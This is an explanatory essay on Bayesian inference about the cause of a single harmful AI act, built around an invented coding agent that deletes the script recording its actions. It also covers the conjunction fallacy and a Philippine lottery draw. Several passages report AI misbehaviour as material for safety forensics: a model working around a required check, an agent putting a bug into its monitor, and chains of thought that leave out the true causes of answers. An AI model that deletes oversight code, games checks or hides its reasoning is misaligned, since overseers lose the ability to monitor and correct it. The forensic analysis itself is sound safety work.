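# Inferring the cause of a single strange AI behaviour: general and specific hypotheses in Bayesian reasoning

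## The problem and the arithmetic it needs

When an AI system does something unusual and harmful, its developers have to find out why, often from a single occurrence. Bayesian reasoning weighs the possible explanations by combining how probable each one was before the event with how likely the event would be if that explanation were true. Usually a general hypothesis competes with a specific one. A general hypothesis, such as that the system made some mistake, tends to start out more probable, but it covers many variants that each predict different behaviour. A specific hypothesis, such as that the system meant to do exactly this, picks out a single variant and makes what happened far less surprising.

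An invented case shows how the two conflict. A developer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands on its own) to speed up a slow set of tests. While doing so, the agent deletes the script that records its actions. An auditor had picked this run at random before it began. The calculation would be different if someone had found the deletion by searching thousands of runs for something odd. The auditor now has to ask whether the agent deleted the script by mistake or to avoid being recorded.

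The answer decides what the developer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, works through nearly the same example, in which a model deletes the code that oversees it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to cut delays, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to subvert oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive protection. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, imagine an agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it, and they too hold that confusion and scheming call for different responses.

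A company that mistakes an AI's deliberate act for a blunder installs a filter that will not stop the behaviour. The opposite mistake leads it to pay for controls it did not need, and may also make people less likely to believe a later, true warning, because they have heard too many sensational stories about AI behaviour.

### Mistakes and misalignment

The researchers who investigate such incidents call the work model forensics. They take their central distinction from a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the harms AI can do partly by who, if anyone, intends them. Model forensics defines a mistake as a harmful act by a system that did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment as a harmful act by a system that knew it was going against what its user or developer wanted. An agent running a power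 grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it did not know the line needed maintenance. A system is misaligned if it confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but its human overseers cannot fault. The paper separates these categories according to the remedies they need. Where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well as it does against human error.

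Shah and colleagues use the word "knew" to cover much more than conscious intention. In their longer definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or in its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system had no information about, as when it jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

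Under such a wide definition, an agent that removes recording scripts because its training rewarded fast tests might well count as misaligned, even though it isn't trying to escape oversight. The invented case needs a narrower definition. The disposition hypothesis is that the agent tends to remove scripts it recognises as monitoring, against wishes it is aware of. The mistake hypothesis is that it has no such tendency and deleted the script by mistake, for example because it took the script for leftover code. Other explanations are possible, and Shah and colleagues warn that their areas of risk overlap and leave gaps, but two hypotheses are enough to set up the arithmetic.

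### Why the auditor cannot just look, or try again

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, is an obvious place to look. A plan to escape monitoring there would be important evidence. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence, because models can leave the true causes of their decisions out of this text, as several earlier studies reviewed in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures omissions in open-weight models, which anyone can download, by planting misleading hints and comparing the reasoning text with the final answer. When the reasoning text acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer omitted it in 55.4 per cent of cases. The study also counted 11.8 per cent of cases as unacknowledged, and recommends examining the model's internal activations in those cases. *Model Incrimination*,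 a research paper on model forensics, accordingly treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses, which experiments must then check.

Repeating the request may not help much either. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one of them. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains how a setting called temperature controls this sampling. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The same prompt can therefore produce a renamed variable in one run and a completely different algorithm in the next.

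With agents, differences between runs build up because each command and its result become part of the text from which the model continues. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. One agent solved an average of 34.4 per cent of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. Runs differed even at a temperature of zero, because rounding, parallel processing and the way servers batch requests introduce small variations.

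*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines which parts of an agent's run vary. Six models did 19 tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings, ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, which are the details a model fills in when it calls a tool. The figure for arguments was only 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. Variation in arguments did not predict failure at the task, and Yagubyan judges it mostly harmless. The name of a file to be deleted is also an argument, so an agent could conceivably delete a useless file in one run and the recording script in another, though the study gives no reason to think that such slips are common.

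Behaviour that looks deliberate also appears in some runs and not others. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email and left it a file showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor a population. The model added its concerns to the email in 65 per cent of runs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, worked around a required check in 13 per cent of runs instead of fixing the errors the check had found. An agent with a disposition may therefore not act on it every time, so a hypothesis about the agent predicts how often a behaviour will occur.

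### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem turns such frequencies into a comparison of explanations. The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before one takes the observation into account. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true. The likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under another is the Bayes factor. The posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses once the observation is in, come from a single multiplication:

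posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The rule follows quickly from the ordinary form of the theorem. Let D stand for the disposition, M for the mistake and E for the deletion, and let P(D | E) be the probability of D given E. Then

P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / P(E)

P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E)

and dividing one line by the other gives

P(D | E) / P(M | E) = [P(D) / P(M)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | M)]

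The overall probability of the deletion, P(E), has cancelled out. This helps because calculating P(E) would require a full list of everything that might make an agent delete the script.

The agent and the numbers in this case are invented. If the agent has the disposition, it deletes the script in 1 run in 10. If only a mistake can cause the deletion, it happens in 1 run in 100,000. That figure already averages over all the errors an agent might make, nearly all of which would not delete the script. The prior odds of the disposition hypothesis against the mistake hypothesis are 1 to 10,000. The Bayes factor is 1/10 divided by 1/100,000, which is 10,000, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1.

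Suppose 100,010 agents each do one run, and 10 of them have the disposition. On average, one of those 10 deletes the script, and one of the other 100,000 deletes it by mistake. An auditor who finds a deletion cannot tell from that alone whether the agent responsible had the disposition.

The auditor has to multiply the prior odds by the strength of the fit, because using only one of them would mean either dismissing the disposition as too rare or finding the agent guilty. Agents with such a disposition hardly exist, but the disposition predicts the deletion ten thousand times better than a mistake does. The deletion therefore raises the probability of the disposition from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, provided there is no third explanation. This leaves the auditor undecided, and a developer who installs only the approval filter has an even chance of having prepared for the wrong problem.

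The result is sensitive to each input. The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows the odds that the behaviour came from a disposition rather than a mistake. All its figures are invented.

| Change to the case | Prior odds | Bayes factor | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| The disposition is a hundred times rarer | 1 to 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
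| Mistakes delete the script in 1 run in 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 100 | 1 to 100 |
| The disposition deletes the script in every run | 1 to 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |

No likelihood can exceed 1, so even a disposition that always led to the deletion would raise the original Bayes factor only tenfold. Most of that factor comes from how rarely a mistake would lead to this particular deletion. An auditor who wants a better estimate may therefore learn more from studying how coding agents make mistakes than from refining the theory of this agent's goal.

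Investigators of a real incident have to supply the probabilities themselves. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* contrasts this with textbook problems about biased coins and sick patients, which state the hypotheses and their predictions. Outside textbooks, one must understand each hypothesis well enough to work out what it predicts, so both the priors and the likelihoods require judgement. *Position* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for misalignment research, asks researchers to list two to five other explanations for a behaviour, such as role-play or confusion, and to report its base rate, meaning how often it occurs in the class of cases to which the present one belongs.

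Low prior odds for misalignment have some support. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours for which closer study turned up benign explanations, and suggests that a reasonable observer will start out sceptical. But the ten were chosen to make that point, and such a list cannot show whether the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 or 1 to 100. In the invented case, the first gives even posterior odds and the second gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the disposition.

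## General and specific hypotheses

An auditor might give prior odds of 1 to 100 that a coding agent is misaligned in some way, and 1 to 10,000 that it is disposed to remove scripts it recognises as monitoring. Both can be right, because this disposition is one of many forms of misalignment. A misaligned agent might instead flatter its users or fake its test results, and never interfere with a monitoring script.

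One hypothesis is nested in another if it is a more specific version of it, so that the broader hypothesis is true whenever the narrower one is. Two hypotheses are rivals if they cannot both be true. The script-removing disposition is nested in misalignment, and both are rivals of the mistake hypothesis. From here on, the mistake hypothesis means that the agent deleted the script by mistake and has no misaligned disposition.

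A vague hypothesis can either include a detailed one or be its rival, so people easily confuse the two relations. "The AI made some mistake" and "the AI meant to do exactly this" are rivals, and strong enough evidence can make the detailed hypothesis more probable. "The AI is misaligned in some way" is just as vague, but it includes the detailed hypothesis, so no evidence can make the detailed one more probable than it.

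This follows from simple counting. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, illustrate it with the residents of a nursing home. The home cannot have more women over 75 than it has people over 75, so a resident picked at random cannot be more likely to be a woman over 75 than to be over 75. Likewise, every agent with the script-removing disposition is a misaligned agent. If D stands for the disposition and G for the general hypothesis that the agent is misaligned in some way, then

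P(D) ≤ P(G)

The same holds after the deletion, E, has come to light:

P(D | E) ≤ P(G | E)

If the evidence rules out every other kind of misalignment, the probability of the specific disposition equals the probability of misalignment in general. It cannot be higher than that, however well the disposition fits the evidence.

### The likelihood of a general hypothesis

To compare misalignment in general with a mistake, the auditor needs the probability that an agent misaligned in some way would delete the script. Some misaligned agents would delete it and others would leave it alone, so the auditor has to average that probability over the specific kinds of misalignment.

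Suppose the general hypothesis divides into variants V1, V2 and so on up to Vn, which exclude one another and together cover every way of being misaligned. A misaligned agent that deletes the script must belong to one of them, so the probability of misalignment and deletion together is a sum:

P(E and G) = P(V1) × P(E | V1) + … + P(Vn) × P(E | Vn)

Dividing both sides by P(G) gives the likelihood:

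P(E | G) = w1 × P(E | V1) + … + wn × P(E | Vn)

Each weight w is the variant's share of the general hypothesis's probability, P(V) / P(G), before the observation. Statisticians call the weighted sum the marginal likelihood, or averaged likelihood. If the variants form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (Wagenmakers and Matzke, 2024) gives the example of a model on which women play better chess than men. The model doesn't specify how much better, so it contains a variant for every possible difference in average rating.

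In the invented case, the prior odds of misalignment against mistake are 1 to 100. The script-removing disposition accounts for one hundredth of the probability of misalignment and leads to the deletion in 1 run in 10. The other variants never lead to it. The averaged likelihood is therefore

P(E | G) = 1/100 × 1/10 + 99/100 × 0 = 1/1,000

A mistake produces the deletion in 1 run in 100,000, so the Bayes factor is 100. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, the same as when the auditor compared the disposition alone with a mistake.

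The earlier count of agents, with 10 that have the disposition and 100,000 that are not misaligned, shows why. Adding 990 agents with other kinds of misalignment makes misalignment more common before any deletion is observed. But the added agents delete nothing, so the ratio of expected deletions between the two original groups stays the same.

The auditor can narrow the mistake hypothesis in the same way. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the agents without a misaligned disposition mistakes recording scripts for leftover code and deletes them in 1 run in 10, and that no other mistake leads to the deletion. The average rate of deletion across all agents without a misaligned disposition is still 1 in 100,000. The table describes the case in three ways, using invented numbers.

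| Comparison | Prior odds | Bayes factor | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script-removing disposition against any mistake | 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Any misalignment against any mistake | 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| Script-removing disposition against confusion with leftover code | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The level of detail makes no difference here as long as the prior and the likelihood describe the same hypothesis, because narrowing misalignment to the disposition divides the prior by 100 and multiplies the likelihood by 100. An auditor who kept the broad prior but used the narrow likelihood would get odds of 100 to 1 against the behaviour being a mistake, with no evidence to justify them.

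The last row also shows why the first comparison can look so lopsided. The Bayes factor of 10,000 in favour of the disposition compares one specific kind of misalignment with every mistake an agent could make. An equally specific mistake predicts the deletion just as well.

Assigning a likelihood of zero to other kinds of misalignment is a simplification, because an agent that flatters its users can also make mistakes. If such agents deleted the script by mistake as often as any other agent does, the averaged likelihood would rise by about 1 per cent. This would have a negligible effect on the odds, but a misaligned agent may still have deleted the script by mistake, so evidence that an agent is misaligned does not settle why it did one particular thing.

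### Confirming a variant while disconfirming the whole

So far the deletion has raised the probability of both the disposition and misalignment in general. An observation can also raise the probability of a variant while lowering that of the general hypothesis that contains it, or the reverse.

Suppose, with a separate set of invented numbers, that a developer has had so much trouble with another agent that it puts the probability of misalignment at 0.5. The script-removing disposition has a probability of 0.01, which is part of that 0.5. An agent with the disposition is certain to delete the script, an agent with any other kind of misalignment never does, and an agent that is not misaligned does so with a probability of 0.1. Then

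P(E) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06

P(D | E) = 0.01 / 0.06 ≈ 0.17

P(G | E) = 0.01 / 0.06 ≈ 0.17

Out of 1,000 such agents, 60 delete the script. Ten of these have the disposition and 50 are not misaligned. The deletion therefore raises the probability of the disposition from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6, and lowers the probability of misalignment from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6.

The deletion makes misalignment less likely, because under nearly all variants of that hypothesis the agent would have left the script alone. Averaged over the variants, the likelihood is only 0.02, a fifth of the likelihood if the agent is not misaligned. A team that had warned of this exact behaviour could truthfully say that the deletion supported its warning, but would be wrong to add that the agent now looked more likely to be misaligned.

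The disposition and misalignment in general end with the same probability, but the deletion confirms the first and disconfirms the second. Confirmation is about how an observation changes a hypothesis's probability, while the posterior is the probability after that change. Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, give two simple measures of confirmation. One subtracts the earlier probability from the later one, and the other divides the later by the earlier. For the disposition, the difference is about +0.16 and the ratio about 17. For misalignment in general, the difference is about −0.33 and the ratio about one third.

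### The Linda problem

People asked how probable a hypothesis is may instead judge how well the evidence confirms it. The best-known evidence for this comes from the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in the early 1980s. Linda is a fictional woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants rank statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

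The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports that between 80 and 90 per cent of participants rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". This ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the error of judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy.

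Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) argue in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy* that a sound judgement of confirmation typically guides the mistaken judgement of probability. Suppose, for illustration, that Linda's description lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The description then confirms the detailed statement and disconfirms the plain one, although the plain one is still more probable. Someone who ranked the statements by confirmation would therefore rank the detailed one first.

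Critics have suggested that participants might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean plausible. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, tried to prevent such readings by offering bets on future events. Participants still often made bets that broke the rule, even though the bets on two events stated that both had to happen. The review chapter concludes that misreadings inflated the original figures, but that a well-chosen and carefully worded scenario can still produce the fallacy in more than half of judgements.

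In the Linda problem, the added detail is both probable and well confirmed, so the result cannot show which property matters. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated these properties in four experiments in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013). In one, participants read that a person, O., has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

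Most people judged that the degree supported the music lessons more than the umbrella, but that O. was more likely to own an umbrella. Of the fallacious answers, 83 per cent involved the music lessons and 17 per cent the umbrella. If a detail's probability drove the fallacy, most of these answers should have involved the umbrella. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79 per cent of the fallacious answers involved being able to ski and 21 per cent having a driving licence. Because these percentages leave out participants who avoided the fallacy, they help explain what attracts people to the error but don't measure how common it is.

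The main rival account attributes the conjunction fallacy to random error. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), propose that people reason according to probability theory, but that noise disturbs their estimates. If an added detail is almost certain, the combined claim is nearly as probable as the plain one, so a small error can reverse their order. The account therefore predicts more fallacies when people's estimates vary more. Some evidence for it comes from combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel out. Adding a person's estimates for "A and B" and "A or B", and subtracting those for A and for B, should give zero, and on average the result is close to that.

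Noise explains the violinist example less well. The umbrella is the more probable detail, so random error should make it the more common wrong answer. *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) accepts several of Costello and Watts's points but, for this reason, rejects their explanation of the fallacy.

Later work casts some doubt on the confirmation account. Fisk and colleagues asked 80 students and staff at an English university to estimate probabilities in five scenarios and to judge how strongly the evidence supported each claim. Between 33 and 44 per cent committed the fallacy, depending on the scenario. In the three scenarios that supplied background evidence, the judged support for the added detail did not significantly predict who would commit it. Participants were more prone to the fallacy when they thought the evidence counted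 against the other claim, as the confirmation account also predicts. But the researchers chose only well-supported details to add, so their study mostly compares stronger with weaker support and does not repeat the contrast between music lessons and an umbrella.

Relevance is another possible explanation for that contrast. Music lessons are clearly relevant to a story about a violinist, whereas an umbrella seems unrelated. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, made the added claim relevant to the conversation without changing its probability or how well the evidence confirmed it. The fallacy became more common, so confirmation is very unlikely to be its only cause.

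Trpin and Hartmann suggest that people respond to how well a statement explains the evidence. They imagine that an egg has hatched and ask which is more probable: that a hen brooded on it, or that it was fertilised and a hen brooded on it. They expect most people to choose the longer statement because it explains the chick better, though they had not tested this. In their model, fertilisation affects hatching only by making it more likely that a hen will brood, so once we know that a hen brooded, the chick provides no further evidence of fertilisation. The confirmation account would therefore predict no fallacy.

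All these influences can affect an auditor looking for the cause of a deletion. The deletion confirms "the agent is misaligned and removes scripts that monitor it" more strongly than "the agent is misaligned". The more specific hypothesis is also more relevant to the incident and explains it better, but it cannot be more probable than the general one.

People seem able to judge the strength of evidence. The review chapter reports an experiment in which students at University College London assessed 56 arguments about their fellow students, such as whether being male or female bears on having a driving licence. The right answers came from a survey of 200 students. Participants judged the effect of the evidence more accurately than the resulting probability, and their judgements of the effect were also more consistent when they were retested 7 to 10 days later. If the same is true of people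 who investigate AI incidents, they would do better to estimate the Bayes factor and the prior odds separately, then multiply them to get the posterior odds.

### Why risky predictions earn more

An observation can strongly support a detailed hypothesis because the hypothesis could so easily have been wrong. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) takes an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain would fit the first prediction and only one would fit the second.

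The second theory is nested in the first, since rain on those dates is one way of having three rainy days. If all 4,060 patterns are equally likely under the first theory, the pattern that occurs has a likelihood of 1 in 4,060 under that theory and 1 under the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 4,060 in favour of the second theory. If the second theory started out 1/4,060 as probable as the first, the two are now equally probable.

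Van Dongen and colleagues express the Bayes factor comparing a nested hypothesis with the broader one that contains it as fit divided by complexity. Complexity is the share of the broader hypothesis's probability that the nested one holds before the observation, and fit is the share it holds afterwards. Since fit cannot exceed 1, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 divided by complexity. In the invented case, the disposition holds one hundredth of the probability of misalignment before the deletion and all of it afterwards, so the Bayes factor is 100, the maximum.

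The same relation can be seen as a penalty on the general hypothesis. The variant of misalignment that best predicts the deletion gives it a probability of 1/10, but the average over all variants is only 1/1,000. This reduction by a factor of 100 is the Bayesian Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two adequate explanations. Here, a simpler hypothesis is one that allows fewer outcomes. Averaging already lowers the likelihood of a hypothesis that spreads its predictions widely, so there is no need to add a preference for simplicity.

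Adding detail to a hypothesis raises its likelihood only if the detail narrows what the hypothesis predicts. An auditor might add that the agent removes monitoring scripts because it resents its developers. If that detail makes the deletion no more probable, it lowers the hypothesis's prior without raising its likelihood.

Real predictions are seldom as exact as the one about Turin. Van Dongen and colleagues work through a fictitious trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. Under a vague hypothesis, treatment A succeeds in less than half of patients and treatment B in more than half. Under a specific one, A succeeds in 20 to 30 per cent and B in 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers compare each hypothesis with a model in which every pair of success rates is equally probable. The vague hypothesis covers 25 per cent of the possible pairs and the specific one covers 1 per cent.

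Suppose each treatment has 20 patients, and 5 recover under A and 15 under B. Both hypotheses fit these results, but the Bayes factor against the unrestricted model is 16.53 for the specific hypothesis and only 3.89 for the vague one, whose Bayes factor cannot exceed 4 whatever the data. With just four patients per treatment and the same proportions, the specific hypothesis has a Bayes factor of 4.37, which is higher than the vague hypothesis reaches with 20 per treatment.

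The vague hypothesis nevertheless remains nearly six times as probable as the specific one. Multiplying each starting probability by its Bayes factor raises the vague hypothesis from 25 per cent to about 97 per cent, and the specific one from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The specific hypothesis is better confirmed if we measure confirmation by dividing the later probability by the earlier one.

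The trial can also produce stronger evidence against the specific hypothesis. Its Bayes factor falls quickly towards zero when the number of recoveries is outside the predicted range, while the vague hypothesis is compatible with a wide range of results. Most possible results of the trial would count against the specific hypothesis. It is still the better one to test, because the experimenter can expect stronger evidence for or against it. On the paper's measure of expected evidence, which counts evidence in either direction, the trial with 20 patients per treatment scores 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one.

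How risky a prediction is depends on the rival hypothesis. Van Dongen and colleagues make this point against the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed any faults in the claim. In one of Mayo's examples, a water plant's cooling system discharges water with a measured average temperature of 152 degrees Fahrenheit. The measurement has a standard error of 1 degree, and 153 degrees would be an emergency. Mayo's measure gives the claim of an emergency a low severity of about 0.16, and this figure would be the same whether the water was normally at 150 degrees or at 100. The Bayes factor, however, does depend on the alternative, since it is about 4.5 for 153 degrees against 150 and astronomically large for 153 against 100.

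A successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if the result was not used to choose the prediction. At the end of a month, anyone can use the weather records to construct a theory on which it had to rain on exactly the days when it did. The theory fits perfectly, but the same procedure would have produced a perfect fit for any other month. The Bayes factor does not take into account how a hypothesis was chosen, because it depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The person using it has to check where the hypothesis came from and give it the prior it would have deserved before anyone saw the result.

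The prediction does not have to be made before the observation. General relativity and Newton's theory gave different figures for how far the sun bends starlight, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the eclipse of 1919 favoured relativity. A physicist who worked out Einstein's figure after seeing the photographs would have reached the same number, because it came from the equations. The likelihood of 1 in 10 for the script-removing disposition also needs a source other than the log, such as earlier tests of how often agents with that disposition delete recording scripts. An auditor might read the log and conclude that the agent wanted to delete this particular script at this particular step. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, but the auditor would have written a different one to fit a different log.

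## The rigged lottery

A lottery is useful for studying hypotheses that fit an observation too well, because the probability of each outcome is easy to work out. On 1 October 2022 the Grand Lotto, a state-run game in the Philippines that draws six numbers from 1 to 55, drew 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, all multiples of nine. Chen reported for CNN, in *More than 400 people won the lotto in the Philippines*, that 433 people had picked these numbers and that each received 545,000 pesos, about 9,200 dollars.

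Aquilino Pimentel, the minority leader in the Philippine Senate, called the result suspicious in a press release, *'Katakataka'* (2022), and considered calling for an investigation. The lottery's operator, the Philippine Charity Sweepstakes Office, said it had found nothing wrong, according to *PCSO* (2022), a report on the news site Philstar.com.

A fair draw makes all 28,989,675 possible combinations equally likely, so the multiples of nine had the same chance as the unremarkable numbers of the draw before. Journalists asked the mathematician Terence Tao for the odds, and he answered in a blog post that this was the wrong question. The figure of 1 in 28,989,675 is only the likelihood of the numbers if the lottery was fair. Judging whether someone rigged it also requires the prior odds of rigging and the likelihood of these numbers in a rigged draw, which depends on how the culprits would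 choose them.

### Tao's rival hypotheses

Tao compared a fair draw with several alternatives. The table gives the prior odds, likelihood and Bayes factor for each alternative relative to a fair draw. The figures for the machine and the divine sign are illustrative because Tao left some of these quantities open.

| Alternative to a fair draw | Prior odds | Likelihood of the six numbers | Bayes factor |
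|---|---|---|---|
| Officials fix the numbers, picking them at random | 1 to 99 for a trusting observer, 1 to 1 for a cynic | 1 in 28,989,675 | 1 |
| Officials fix the numbers and avoid conspicuous ones | No higher than for officials in general | Below 1 in 28,989,675 | Below 1 |
| A cult devoted to multiples of nine fixes the draw | Minute | 1 | 28,989,675 |
| A faulty machine draws only unusual patterns | Low | About 1 in 29,000 | About 1,000 |
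| A divine being sends a sign through some lottery | Left open | About 1 in 26 million | About 1.1 |

Corrupt officials are the obvious suspects. NZ Herald's *'Everything can be explained'* mentions that courts had convicted some Sweepstakes Office officials of bribery and other charges over the previous decade, and that officials in one case had pocketed prize money. But the draw is no evidence that officials chose the winning numbers at random and passed them to their friends. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* explains that such officials would draw the multiples of nine exactly as often as an honest machine would, so the trusting observer's odds stay at 1 to 99 and the cynic's stay even.

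Real fraudsters would probably avoid such a conspicuous set of numbers, in which case the draw is slight evidence that the lottery was honest. They would also have a financial reason to avoid it. *Can 433 people win lottery jackpot* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022) notes that a player's choice of numbers affects how many people will share the prize. A fraudster who fixes the draw would therefore want numbers that nobody else will play.

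Tao's invented cult worships multiples of nine, treats 1 October as its holiest day and makes the machine select only those multiples. There are only six of them between 1 and 55, so the result is certain if the hypothesis is true. The draw multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by almost 29 million. Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 would become about 2,900 to 1 in its favour, but nobody had grounds for a prior anywhere near that high. The hypothesis specifies a number, a date, a lottery and an ability to control the machine, and each of these details lowers the prior. If the prior odds are 1 to a trillion, the posterior odds are still only about 1 to 34,000.

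The likelihood is much harder to find for a machine that has broken down and draws only unusual patterns. Tao's rough rule is to divide the probability equally among all the combinations that count as unusual. If there are about 29,000 of them, each has a likelihood of 1 in 29,000, a thousand times higher than in a fair draw. Taken alone, the first draw therefore seems to support this kind of fault, but the next draw counts against it. On 3 October the numbers were 8, 10, 12, 14, 26 and 51, which such a machine should not have produced.

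Someone who favours the faulty-machine hypothesis could reply that the fault lasted only a day, or that 8, 10, 12 and 14 are a pattern too. The first reply adds a detail to the hypothesis, which lowers its prior. The second lengthens the list of unusual combinations, which lowers the likelihood of each one, including the multiples of nine.

The hypothesis that a divine being wanted to place a sign in this particular draw would have the same Bayes factor of about 1,000. But the more general hypothesis, that the being wanted to place a sign in some lottery, leaves thousands of draws to choose from. Suppose the being picks one of 10,000 draws at random. The Philippine draw then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying the sign and is otherwise fair, so the multiples of nine are only about 1.1 times as probable as in a fair lottery. Tao takes no position on the prior and doesn't need to, because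 a Bayes factor this close to 1 will hardly change anyone's mind.

The number of winners needs its own explanation. If a million people had each bought one ticket and chosen their numbers at random, the expected number of winners would have been about 0.03. But many people do not choose at random. The six winning numbers lie along a diagonal on the Philippine ticket, and FlowingData's *Impossible or improbable lottery results* (2022) adds that nine is a lucky number in some cultures. If a tenth of those million buyers followed some pattern, only about 1 in 230 of them had to choose this one to produce that many winners.

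Other lotteries show how many players can choose the same numbers. Tinbergen Institute's *The Whims of a Lottery* describes an American draw in January 2011 that shared four numbers with a fictional winning ticket in the television series *Lost*. As a result, 41,763 people won 150 dollars each. The habits of ticket buyers account for the 433 winners without any fraud, and nobody disputes the prior for this explanation.

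Tao concludes from these cases that an alternative is worth taking seriously only if it has a reasonable prior, makes the event much more probable than the ordinary explanation does, and fits the other available evidence. The random-officials hypothesis doesn't make the event much more probable, the cult hypothesis has too low a prior, and the machine hypothesis doesn't fit the draw of 3 October.

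### A broad prior with a narrow likelihood

"The lottery was rigged" can seem to meet Tao's conditions if its meaning shifts during the argument. Tao describes how an advocate can exploit this by leaving the accusation vague. The audience then judges how probable rigging is by thinking of corruption in general, which is common enough, but judges how well rigging explains the numbers by thinking of a culprit who wanted exactly those numbers. A trusting observer who reasoned this way would multiply prior odds of 1 to 99 by 28,989,675 and conclude that the lottery was rigged, at odds of about 293,000 to 1.

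That calculation uses the prior for rigging in general but the likelihood for the cult. The likelihood for rigging in general is an average over all possible culprits, weighted by their probability. If the cult accounts for a trillionth of the probability of rigging, it adds only about 0.00003 to the Bayes factor. If nearly all the other culprits choose at random, the factor stays close to 1 and the odds stay close to 1 to 99.

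An auditor can make the same error without meaning to mislead. In the invented case of the coding agent, the auditor might reason that agents are sometimes misaligned, and that an agent that wanted to escape monitoring would delete the recording script. Both statements are reasonable, but the auditor would be taking the prior odds from the general hypothesis of misalignment, 1 to 100, and the Bayes factor from the specific disposition to remove the script, 10,000. Multiplying them gives odds of 100 to 1 instead of even odds.

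The result is a hundred times too high because the disposition makes up one hundredth of the probability of misalignment. If it made up one thousandth, the same error would make the odds a thousand times too high. The error is therefore largest for the motives most closely tailored to the incident, since these have the smallest share of the general hypothesis's probability.

A company defending its product can make the same error in the opposite direction. It might argue that agents make mistakes all the time, and that an agent that took the script for leftover code would naturally delete it. In the invented case, an agent with this confusion is as likely to delete the script as one with the disposition. Combining that likelihood with the prior for mistakes of every kind gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that the deletion was a mistake. The correct odds are again even, because this particular confusion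 is as rare as the disposition.

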